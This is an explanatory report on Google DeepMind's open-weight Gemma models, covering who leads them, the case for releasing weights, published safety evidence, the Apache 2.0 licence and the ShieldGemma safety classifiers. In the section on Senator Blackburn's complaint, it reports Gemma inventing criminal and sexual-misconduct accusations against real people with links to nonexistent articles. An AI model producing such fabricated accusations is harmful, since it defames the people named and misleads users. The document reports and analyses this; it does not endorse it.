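# Who leads Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma models, and how they are released

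## What is Gemma, and who leads it?

Gemma is a family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes for anyone to download and run. The models respond in text to text and, in later generations, to images and sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes them as lightweight and built from the same technology as Gemini, the company's main commercial family. Google introduced the first Gemma models in February 2024, according to *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025), an academic comparison of language models. The fourth generation came out in 2026.

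The team's latest credits list no single head of Gemma. Clément Farabet, a vice president at Google DeepMind, and Olivier Lacombe, a product manager, signed its announcements in August 2026. Léonard Hussenot runs the team that turns the raw models into usable assistants. Armand Joulin led the research on the first three generations and was still a core contributor in July 2026. Tris Warkentin, who handled product management at the launch, now has a less central role.

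### Weights, and what people can do with them

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights are the billions of numbers inside that function, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and alter it without asking permission. The term is narrower than "open source". The first Gemma release consisted of weights and code for running them, while the team described the training data only in outline, as mostly English web documents, mathematics and code.

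The makers of many commercial models instead sell API access. A customer sends a request to the maker's servers and gets back only the answer. The maker can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse and close an account. In *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on the first models, the Gemma Team acknowledges giving up this layer of defence. The team calls the release irreversible and writes that it "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", whatever the terms of use forbid.

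Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It costs far less than training from scratch, so a hospital or a hobbyist can afford it. It can add abilities. For example, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) mentions Navarasa 2.0, a Gemma model that outside developers tuned for 15 Indian languages. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's refusal of harmful requests also comes from training.

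Gemma models come in two versions. The pretrained version has learned only to continue text, so given a question, it may well produce more questions. The instruction-tuned version has had extra training to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. For the first generation, this training took two steps. First, the team trained the model on example requests paired with good replies. Then human raters chose between pairs of replies, and the team fitted a scoring function r to their choices, assuming that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)). The team used this function to train the model further towards replies that score well.

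The team filters harmful material out of the pretraining data, which benefits both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. It then trains only the instruction-tuned version to avoid harmful replies. Anyone who downloads the pretrained version therefore gets a model with no refusal training to undo by fine-tuning.

### Four generations and a billion downloads

The team has written a technical report on each main generation. The last two are *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

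| Generation | Date | Sizes | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 (launch) | 2B, 7B | Text only, mainly English |
| Gemma 2 | August 2024 (report) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Small models trained to imitate a larger one |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 (report) | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Images; much longer inputs |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 (report) | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B | Sound in the three smaller sizes; a "thinking" mode that reasons before it replies |

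The sizes are in billions (B) of parameters (here, the same as weights), but the labels are inexact. The "7B" model of 2024 has about 8.5 billion parameters, including the table that turns word pieces into numbers. The E in E2B stands for "effective". That model has about 5 billion parameters, but nearly half are in lookup tables not counted in the label. The 26B-A4B model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one piece of text, which makes it fast for its size.

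All of them are deliberately small by the standards of 2026. With the weights stored at lower precision, the smallest Gemma 4 model takes up 0.8 gigabytes for text work, which fits on a phone, and the largest takes up 19.2, which fits on a single good graphics card. Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced the middle size on 3 June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* and pitched it for use on laptops.

The 31B model is small but capable. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, it scored 1451 on 19 June 2026, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 57-point gap means that people would prefer Gemma's answer about 42% of the time. The best open-weight model on the list, GLM 5.1, scored 1475 with 744 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as Gemma. Gemma 3's largest model scored 1366. Arena measures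 what people like in a chat, and Gemma does less well on harder work. In the team's own tests, the 31B model solved 36% of the tasks in a demanding benchmark of command-line jobs.

On 20 August 2026 Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that developers had published more than 100,000 variants over two years. Neither figure measures the number of users, because an automated system may download the same files every time it starts, and many variants probably have almost no users. The variants show that people alter these models as well as run them.

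### The people in the credits

Each technical report ends with a list of names sorted by role, and these lists are the best dated record of who did what.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armand Joulin | One of three leads | Lead | Lead | Core contributor |
| Clément Farabet | Executive sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Core contributor |
| Tris Warkentin | Product management | Support | Support | Contributor |
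| Ludovic Peran | Product management | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
| Olivier Lacombe | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Core contributor |
| Léonard Hussenot | Core contributor | Core contributor | Technical lead | Core contributor |

The other two leads from 2024, Noah Fiedel and Evan Senter, no longer had that title by Gemma 2. They are listed as sponsors of Gemma 3 but do not appear in the Gemma 4 list.

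The last column needs careful reading because the Gemma 4 team replaced "lead", "sponsor" and "support" with two alphabetical lists, core contributors and contributors. More than seventy people are core contributors. Joulin's apparent step down and Farabet's apparent move into hands-on work may therefore reflect only the new headings. The contrast between Lacombe and Warkentin is better evidence, since they appear on different lists and other documents support it.

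**Armand Joulin** is the only person the team named as a lead three times in a row. Joulin was listed first among the technical leads, whose number grew from two to four. Joulin had earlier co-written the 2023 paper that introduced Llama, Meta's open-weight model and Gemma's best-known rival, and also co-wrote the 2025 paper on VaultGemma, a small variant whose training method limits what the model can reveal about its training data. Joulin's current role is less clear, because the July 2026 credits list Joulin among the core contributors but give no one a title. The last record of Joulin as Gemma's lead is from March 2025.

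**Clément Farabet** is the senior executive most closely tied to the models. Farabet's personal website gives the title "VP of AI Engineering" at Google DeepMind. This may be out of date, since the newest dated item on the site is a podcast from July 2025, and the technical reports give no job titles to check it against. Farabet took a doctorate in computer vision under Yann LeCun and Laurent Najman, and helped design Torch, the ancestor of PyTorch, the software that much AI research runs on. Farabet then co-founded the image-search company MadBits, sold it to Twitter, worked on a machine-learning team there, and spent six years at the chip maker NVIDIA building the systems behind its self-driving work.

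Besides Gemma, Farabet's job at Google DeepMind has included Gemini 2.0 and a service for live conversation with Gemini. The website calls Gemma 2 an "open Gemini" that ranked first among open models on the Arena leaderboard. If so, it did not stay there long. A table in the team's own August 2024 report places four open models above it.

**Tris Warkentin** came to Gemma from product work. According to Google Research's *Tris Warkentin* profile, he began in machine learning for display advertising, moved to tools for TensorFlow (Google's software for building models), and then joined the product team at Google Brain, which launched the Bard chatbot and the PaLM and Imagen models. In November 2023, three months before Gemma's launch, Warkentin, Farabet and Fiedel co-wrote a paper with others that proposed levels for rating progress towards artificial general intelligence.

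Warkentin's undated Google Research profile lists the current title as Product Management Director and describes the job as turning research advances into new products for Google DeepMind. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (April 2026), on a medical variant of Gemma, lists Warkentin as a sponsor, and the Gemma 4 credits from July 2026 list Warkentin as a contributor. Warkentin probably still works on new products at Google DeepMind and backs some Gemma variants, but no longer leads the main Gemma models.

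**Olivier Lacombe** now leads Gemma, at least on the product side. Google Cloud's 2026 speaker biography, *Olivier Lacombe*, lists Lacombe as a Group Product Manager who leads product and go-to-market strategy for both Gemma and Gemini Nano, Google's model for phones, and who led the launch of Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Lacombe previously held leadership roles at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and at Android Intelligence. Lacombe is missing from the Gemma 3 credits of March 2025 but was signing announcements by June 2026, so the handover from Warkentin probably happened between those dates.

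**Léonard Hussenot** leads the Gemma post-training team, according to the personal page *Léonard Hussenot*, which gives the rank of Senior Staff Research Scientist. Hussenot's doctorate, split between Google Brain and the French institute INRIA, dealt with reinforcement and imitation learning, methods that post-training uses. Hussenot has also worked on post-training for Bard and Gemini. The job matters a good deal for safety because an instruction-tuned model learns what to refuse during post-training, so Hussenot's team influences how Gemma behaves on release day more directly than any of the executives do.

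### The chain above them

The first report lists ten executive sponsors. The team does not define the term, but in a large company a sponsor is usually the person who secures staff and computing power. Gemma needs a lot of both. The largest Gemma 4 model, for example, was trained on 10,240 of Google's own AI chips. Besides Farabet, the sponsors included Koray Kavukcuoglu, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Demis Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. All four changed jobs in August 2026.

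In their memo to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. The memo also said that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat. It did not mention Vinyals, but according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, listed four founders: Dean, Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had been the technical co-leads of Gemini.

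The leadership change had little to do with open models, as far as anyone has reported. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* gave as background a late flagship Gemini model, departures to rival laboratories and staff resignations over a Pentagon contract. Google did not attribute the change to delays, and a spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected. Some employees told Axios that they saw the new title as a loss of independence, since Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu is one of Google's senior vice presidents.

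The effect on Gemma is probably modest. Dean and Vinyals sponsored the first three generations, but neither appears in the credits for the fourth, which came out the month before they left. Those credits list Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as contributors. Kavukcuoglu and Farabet published together in LeCun's group in 2010 and built Torch together, and that history may help Gemma when it competes with Gemini for chips. The memos mention Gemma once, for its download count.

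### Who answers for release safety

None of the four technical reports names a person or council that approves Gemma releases on safety grounds. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the team worked with "internal safety and responsible AI teams" and followed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them. The team promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. The report does not explain who must have that confidence or who could overrule a product team that has it.

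The credits and acknowledgments give only hints about who had the final say. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the laboratory's main paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, is listed as a sponsor of Gemma 2 and a contributor to Gemma 4, but is not on the Gemma 3 list. In the first Gemma report, the team thanked Gemini Safety and a responsible-AI group at Google Research.

The team wrote in *Gemma 2* that, because the models are open, upholding safety "also relies on downstream developers", and gave an email address for its work on reports of misuse. Inside Google, formal responsibility now runs up to Kavukcuoglu and then to Pichai. In his memo, Pichai puts Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, but does not mention who decides whether a set of weights is safe to publish.

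## Why does Google DeepMind release open models, and does its argument hold?

Google DeepMind justifies publishing Gemma's weights by arguing that open models spread the benefits of AI and help outsiders make it safer, while adding almost no danger because people already have access to stronger systems. That was about right in 2024, and for the worst kinds of misuse it probably still is, since anyone can download several models that rate higher than Gemma 4. However, Google now publishes less safety evidence than it did in 2024, although the models are far more capable. The argument also sets no limit for the industry as a whole, because each developer can justify its releases by pointing to the others' models.

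### The argument of 2024

The Gemma Team made its fullest case for open models in the first technical report, *Gemma*. It expected open weights to lower costs for new companies and independent developers, and to lead to applications in science, education and the arts. It published the pretrained versions partly to encourage safety research, because outsiders can study a model's inner workings only if they have its weights.

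The team weighed these benefits against two risks. People could fine-tune the models for malicious purposes, such as producing disinformation, deepfakes or illegal material. The models could also produce toxic language, invented facts or leaked personal data that honest developers didn't expect. To make up for the missing API filters, the team cleaned the training data, tested the models before release and gave developers a toolkit for building their own safeguards.

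The team did not estimate the size of either risk. Its only premise was that Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk from AI, given "the capabilities of larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem". This is an argument from marginal risk, meaning how much a release increases expected harm beyond what would be expected from the models the public already has. The marginal risk can be close to zero even when the total expected harm is large.

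The first Gemma probably made almost no difference to someone who wanted a small model for writing propaganda. Mistral 7B, an open model of about the same size, was already available and averaged 54.0 across the report's 18 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for Gemma 7B.

The team also cautioned that release is irreversible, that the harms of open models are "not yet well defined", and that there was no established way to evaluate them. It said that as capabilities grew, it might turn to longer testing, staggered releases (for example, to a small group first) or other forms of access. Google keeps its strongest models, the Gemini family, behind an API, but there is little sign that it staggers releases within Gemma. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), the company released four sizes together in April 2026, including the largest.

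Because published weights can't be recalled, releasing them needs a stronger justification than the team's conclusion suggests. The team was confident that the benefits outweighed the risks, but that compares publishing the weights with doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of 10 a year and has a one-in-ten chance of enabling misuse that does 60 in harm every year. Over five years, publishing the weights would bring an average net benefit of 5 × (10 − 6) = 20, so the benefits do outweigh the risks. But if the maker sold API access instead, and shut the model down after the first year if the misuse occurred, the average net benefit would be 40.

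In this example, API access remains the better choice unless it loses more than about 43% of the benefits. Defenders of open weights can reply that it often loses more. An API is no use to a hospital that isn't allowed to send records to outside servers, someone whose phone has no connection, or a researcher who needs to examine the model's internals.

### The commercial case

Google's staff have also given business reasons. At the launch briefing, covered by VentureBeat, Google's head of developer relations, Jeanine Banks, said that developers often try an idea through an API and then customise an open model. She wanted Google to be the only company offering both. The launch post, also titled *Gemma*, announced $300 of credit for first-time Google Cloud customers. Free weights can therefore bring in paying customers, which is a good reason to publish them but doesn't affect whether publishing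 them is safe.

Tris Warkentin, then Gemma's product manager, told the same briefing that these were "the safest models that we could possibly put out" at their sizes. Warkentin also argued that Google needs feedback from developers and researchers around the world to build better safety systems. The organisers' summary of an undated talk by Clément Farabet, in *Google Gemma and Open Source AI Models*, describes Gemini as the cloud model for complex reasoning and Gemma as the efficient model that people can customise and run on their own devices.

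Competition with China would be another obvious reason, but neither the launch briefing nor Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the post that explains the new licence, mentions it. Google may still have chosen the licence in response to that competition. The Chinese company Alibaba uses the same licence for its open model Qwen 3.5, according to *Google releases Gemma 4*, a summary by the consultancy DataNorth.

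### Marginal risk in 2026

Larger and stronger open models exist. Six open models, all Chinese, rate above Gemma 4 31B in the June 2026 Arena rankings, which *Gemma 4 Technical Report* reproduces. Three (GLM 5.1, GLM 5.2 and MiMo V2.5 Pro) lead by more than the margins of error, but people would still prefer Gemma's answer to the top model's about 47% of the time. Arena does not measure skill at hacking or chemistry, so this is only indirect evidence about misuse. Still, if Google had kept Gemma 4 to itself, a well-equipped criminal would have had other models at least as good.

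Those six models are too large for a criminal with one graphics card. The smallest has 744 billion parameters. Stored at the same precision as the compact version of Gemma 4 31B, it would need more than 400 gigabytes of memory, against Gemma's 19. Anyone can rent a server that large, but renting costs money and leaves records. Gemma 4's main selling points are that it is capable, cheap to alter and able to run in private, so it is most likely to add risk where people want that combination.

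The 2024 wording doesn't specify which systems count as accessible. If the comparison includes closed models, almost any open release looks harmless, since the best closed models are usually ahead. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026. But an open model of equal ability would still give something new to a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would cut off. The fair comparison is with other models that have equally weak safeguards.

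Critics' deeper objection is that the same reasoning would justify each developer's release in turn. If ten companies each release a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together the ten releases account for all of the change.

The best reply is that others already release more capable open models, so Google would change almost nothing by withholding its own. Withholding them might even make things worse, if developers then built on less thoroughly tested models. This is a good defence of Gemma 4, but it holds only while others have more capable open models, and it depends partly on people leaving the safety training in place.

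### What Google's safety policy allows

Google has since written marginal risk into its rules. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" as abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. A model reaches one such level if it could give people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures that help against a world without generative AI, so the existence of other models does not change the threshold.

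Other models matter at the next step. Google treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptable to release. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires two things:

- Safeguards must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. In judging this, Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.
- Security around the weights must be adequate, unless Google judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

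The policy therefore does not rule out publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Most of the safeguards it lists, such as monitoring, checks on users and closing accounts, stop working once people download the weights. Google also acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into a model. The decision to publish such a model would then depend almost entirely on marginal risk and how Google weighs the benefits. The comparison with other models is at least fairer than the one in 2024, because Google now asks whether those models have safeguards too.

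It is unclear how much of this applied to Gemma 4. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026, two weeks after the first Gemma 4 models and before the 12B model in June. The Gemma Team cites the 2024 version. Google promises a full capability assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. For models behind the frontier, it says only that it may run a lighter check to see whether a full assessment is needed. Gemma is well behind Gemini, so it may have received only the lighter check.

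### The published safety evidence

For Gemma 1, the team published results from human raters who compared its answers with those of Mistral 7B on about 400 prompts that tested basic safety. Gemma's 7B model won 58% of the comparisons at launch, and a revised version, 1.1, won 63.5%, with ties counted as half a win. That is a clear lead over one rival, but it doesn't show that Gemma was as safe as it could be.

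In automated tests, Gemma 1.1 7B produced slightly less toxic text than Mistral but scored lower on truthfulness, 45.3 to 48.5. The team also tested whether the models leaked personal data. It gave them the first 50 word pieces of documents from the training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. The team found some personal details in the reproduced passages, but nothing in the most sensitive category.

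None of this shows whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Google's launch post mentions tests of "capabilities for dangerous activities" and refers readers to the model card, the fact sheet published with the weights. But the technical report gives no results from those tests.

The Gemma 2 report has the most on this question. The team tested the model's skill at hacking and persuasion, its knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to copy itself and acquire resources. Gemma 2 beat an earlier Gemma coding model on the easier hacking challenges but did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the much less detailed Gemma 3 report, the team describes the model's weapons-related knowledge and rate of policy violations as low, but gives no comparable set of scores.

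For Gemma 4, the team reports "major improvements" over earlier models in every category of content safety and "minimal policy violations" in tests without filters, but gives no rates. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats these statements under "Evaluation Results", also without figures, and adds that the model went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Neither document reports results for weapons knowledge or hacking.

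Over the same period, the largest model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42% for Gemma 3 to 84% for Gemma 4. Its competitive programming rating rose from 110 to 2150. These skills are useful for ordinary work, but they would also make a model more helpful to someone planning an attack. Google may well have run the relevant tests, and publishing hazardous details would be unwise, but it could publish overall scores, as it did for Gemma 2.

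Even a precise violation rate would measure only how the instruction-tuned model behaves as released. The most useful test of an open model would measure what it can do after a determined person has removed its safety training.

### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

Until 2026 Google released Gemma under its own terms, which included a policy on prohibited uses. On launch day the developer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that the terms also required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison disliked this clause because people often run their own copy of a model so that updates cannot break their work, but later found that such clauses were not unusual.

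Gemma 4 was the first generation released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the software on a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. In its April 2026 post, Google said that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and that they would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". It cited a system that automates state licensing in Ukraine and a project covering India's 22 official languages as examples of what people build with Gemma. The public bodies and companies behind such projects have lawyers who already know Apache 2.0, so the change probably removed an obstacle for them.

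In return, Google gave up its contractual control over how people use the model. Under the old terms, it could tell a company to change a product that broke the prohibited-use policy. Apache 2.0 has no such policy, and the licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions. Criminal uses are still illegal, and the change probably makes little difference to determined criminals, since the team had admitted in 2024 that the old terms would not stop them. It matters more for legal but harmful products made by businesses that would have obeyed those terms.

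The new licence also fits poorly with the Gemma 4 report, in which the team says it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can watch public variants and read complaints, but it receives no usage data from a copy running on someone's laptop.

### The Blackburn complaint

Google learned in autumn 2025 that it could only partly withdraw Gemma. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said that Gemma had invented criminal accusations against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that such "hallucinations" were a known problem and that the company was working on them.

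The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Sundar Pichai with a second example. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma answered with an allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 state senate campaign and links to nonexistent news articles. No one had made such an accusation, and the campaign was in 1998. Blackburn called the answer defamation, said it was part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

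Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, on 31 October. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, the company said it had never meant Gemma for consumers and that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, replied in a letter a week after the complaint, according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). He wrote that the same thing happens with names from any political side, and that small open models are tools for developers to customise and are "not designed to be factual assistants".

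Blackburn did not accept this. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, a release from the senator's office dated 21 November 2025, Blackburn pointed out that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. Blackburn also reported that Gemini invented nothing when asked the same question, and concluded that Google's design choices caused the harm.

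Blackburn was right about the weights, because Google could close its own website but could not correct or recall the copies that other people held. The evidence for political bias is much weaker, since two examples do not show that Gemma treats conservatives worse than others. Bhatia suggested the right test, swapping in other names, but Axios reported no results from it.

The comparison with Gemini is more useful, though it does not prove that Google could have fixed Gemma's weights, since a larger model may simply make fewer mistakes. But AI Studio ran on Google's own servers, and in 2024 the Gemma Team had listed hallucination among the risks that API filters can reduce. Google therefore had the means to block the false answer it had to explain to a senator, at least on its own site.

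Gemma was back in AI Studio by April 2026, when DataNorth listed the site among the places to use Gemma 4. Starbuck had sued Google over false statements by its AI, and on 24 July 2026 Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether Google is liable.

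## What do the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit and ShieldGemma do?

The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit is Google's free collection of advice and software for people who build products on open models. ShieldGemma is its family of ready-made safety classifiers, models that score text or images for violations of a written policy. They replace some of the filtering that a company selling API access would do on its own servers. ShieldGemma was competitive with other classifiers in 2024, but newer ones now do better, especially at judging a model's answers, and Google does not appear to have made a version based on Gemma 4. The tools help developers who want a safe product but do not stop others from building an unsafe one.

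### The toolkit

API filters don't come with the weights, so a company that puts Gemma into a homework app has to add its own. The company also has to decide what the app should refuse. Google can't do this well without knowing who will use the app, because a frank answer about drug doses may suit a nurse but not a child.

Google launched the toolkit with the first Gemma models in February 2024. Its three main parts were guidance on writing a content policy, a method for building a classifier to enforce it, and a debugging tool called the Learning Interpretability Tool. This tool estimates how much each part of a prompt affected the model's output, so a developer can find the instruction that caused a bad answer.

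The classifier method is useful for companies with unusual policies. The developer freezes a model's weights and trains only a small set of added numbers, which takes little data and computing power. In Google's *Agile Classifiers* guide, a Gemma model trained this way reached an F1 score of 0.80 with 200 examples from a hate-speech dataset and 0.84 with 800. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms.) Jessica Hoffmann, who co-wrote the research behind the method, says in a set of slides that about 80 examples are enough to match the best classifiers.

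In October 2024 Google extended the toolkit to models from any developer. Mullins (2024), in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, announced two new tools and an easier way to run the debugging tool on Google Cloud:

- SynthID Text watermarks a model's output. It slightly shifts the choice of words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a matching detector can find.
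- The Model Alignment library rewrites prompts. A developer describes what is wrong with the model's answers, and a second model, such as Gemini, turns the complaint into better instructions.

By September 2025, Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* page also offered a tool for comparing two models' answers side by side, and links to moderation services that run on Google's servers. Those services are little use to a developer who chose Gemma to keep data in-house. The toolkit's tutorial for the classifier method, Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma*, still used a first-generation 2B model in July 2026.

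### How ShieldGemma scores a text

ShieldGemma is a set of ready-made classifiers for harmful content, so developers don't have to build their own. Google released it in July 2024 in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, all fine-tuned from Gemma 2. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024) lists four core contributors: Wenjun Zeng, Yuchi Liu, Ryan Mullins and Ludovic Peran, who was one of the product managers for the first Gemma. The classifiers cover six kinds of harm: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content (such as instructions for explosives or suicide), harassment, violence, and obscenity.

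Most of ShieldGemma's training data is synthetic. The team used language models, mainly Gemini, to write 50,000 user requests and 50,000 request-and-answer pairs, spread across topics, harms and uses. One example is a request for a report on how hot-headed head chefs are. The team then generated 20,000 harder or more varied examples and added 14,000 from a public Anthropic dataset.

Labelling all of these by hand would have been slow, so the team selected 15,000. It grouped similar examples to avoid near-duplicates, and mostly chose those where the first Gemma's predictions of whether the text broke a policy were least certain. Three people rated each example, and the majority rating became its label. The team trained on 10,500 examples and kept 4,500 for testing. To reduce bias, it also copied training examples, swapped one identity for another, such as one nationality for another, and kept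 the original labels.

To check a text, the developer gives ShieldGemma the text and one written policy, and asks whether the text violates it. The model is meant to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The developer ignores any further words and reads how strongly the model favours each of the two. If Y and N are the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", the score is:

p = (exp(Y/T) + α) / (exp(Y/T) + exp(N/T) + 2α)

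Raising T or α pulls the score towards 0.5, which makes the classifier less confident. In its tests, the team set T to 1 and α to 0, which reduces the formula to 1 / (1 + exp(N − Y)). The score then depends only on the difference between Y and N, so the model's raw outputs, called logits, give the same result. With logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The developer repeats this for each policy and takes the highest score as the overall result.

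### Choosing a threshold

A score of 0.82 blocks nothing until the developer sets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the app would block this text, and at 0.9 it would let it through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 15 | 50 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.71 |
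| 0.9 | 30 | 70 | 1 | 0.46 |

F1 is twice the number of harmful messages caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. The first two rows have almost the same F1 but would suit different products. A children's app should probably accept 50 false alarms to catch 25 more harmful messages, while a forum for crime novelists might not.

Google leaves this choice to the developer. The ShieldGemma Team warns that its models may be too cautious and recommends adjusting the threshold for each use. Google adds in the toolkit's guidance that over-filtering can itself cause harm.

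### Google's own results

The team compared ShieldGemma with other classifiers on its own test data and two public datasets, OpenAI Moderation (1,680 texts from the web) and ToxicChat (about 10,000 prompts). The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for detecting any kind of harm.

| | Team's prompts | Team's responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.5 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
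| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.8 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 83.0 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.9 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | – | – | 75.8 | 61.6 |

On the two public datasets, the 9B model's average F1 was 4.3 points above WildGuard's and 6.4 above GPT-4's. It also beat Meta's first Llama Guard by 10.8 points on AU-PRC, a measure that combines performance at every threshold. The 2B model did nearly as well as the larger ones, which helps anyone who has to run a filter on every message.

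ShieldGemma does lead its rivals, but by less than it appears. The team wrote that every size beat every rival, but WildGuard scored higher than the 2B and 9B models on ToxicChat. ShieldGemma's F1 scores also use whichever threshold worked best on each dataset. A developer couldn't know that threshold in advance, and WildGuard couldn't benefit from the same choice because it only outputs yes or no. Two of the four columns also come from data made the same way as ShieldGemma's training data.

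### Independent tests of the text models

Rival developers report much worse results. Alibaba's Qwen team tested ShieldGemma against its own classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also compares ShieldGemma with its developers' own classifier, and ShieldGemma 9B had the lowest average of 16 classifier set-ups on both English prompts and English responses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested ShieldGemma in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, measuring AU-PRC. These researchers had no classifier of their own to promote, though two of them work at Google.

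| Test | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, prompts (F1) | 70.4 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, prompts (F1) | 67.9 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Tasawong and colleagues, prompts (AU-PRC) | 78.3 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, responses (F1) | 62.2 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, responses (F1) | 57.5 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Tasawong and colleagues, responses (AU-PRC) | 66.5 | 77.7 | 81.6 |

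The first two tests here use Qwen3Guard's strict mode. Its developers report a score of 90.0 on prompts, but they got it by choosing the better of two modes for each dataset.

ShieldGemma's deficit on prompts nearly disappears in the test that doesn't depend on a threshold. Tasawong and colleagues also found that its F1 peaks at a threshold of about 0.1 and then falls, so testing it at the usual 0.5 underrates it. The threshold probably explains a good part of the change, but it may not explain all of it because the datasets also differ. On responses, ShieldGemma is well behind in all three tests. Developers who use it to check a model's responses before users see them can expect it to miss more than newer classifiers do.

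Tasawong and colleagues gave the same task to the ordinary Gemma 3 4B, which had no extra safety training. It scored 79.6 on prompts and 72.8 on responses, beating a ShieldGemma classifier more than twice its size, because the underlying models had improved enough since 2024 to outweigh the benefit of ShieldGemma's fine-tuning.

ShieldGemma's smaller training set is another likely reason for the gap. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

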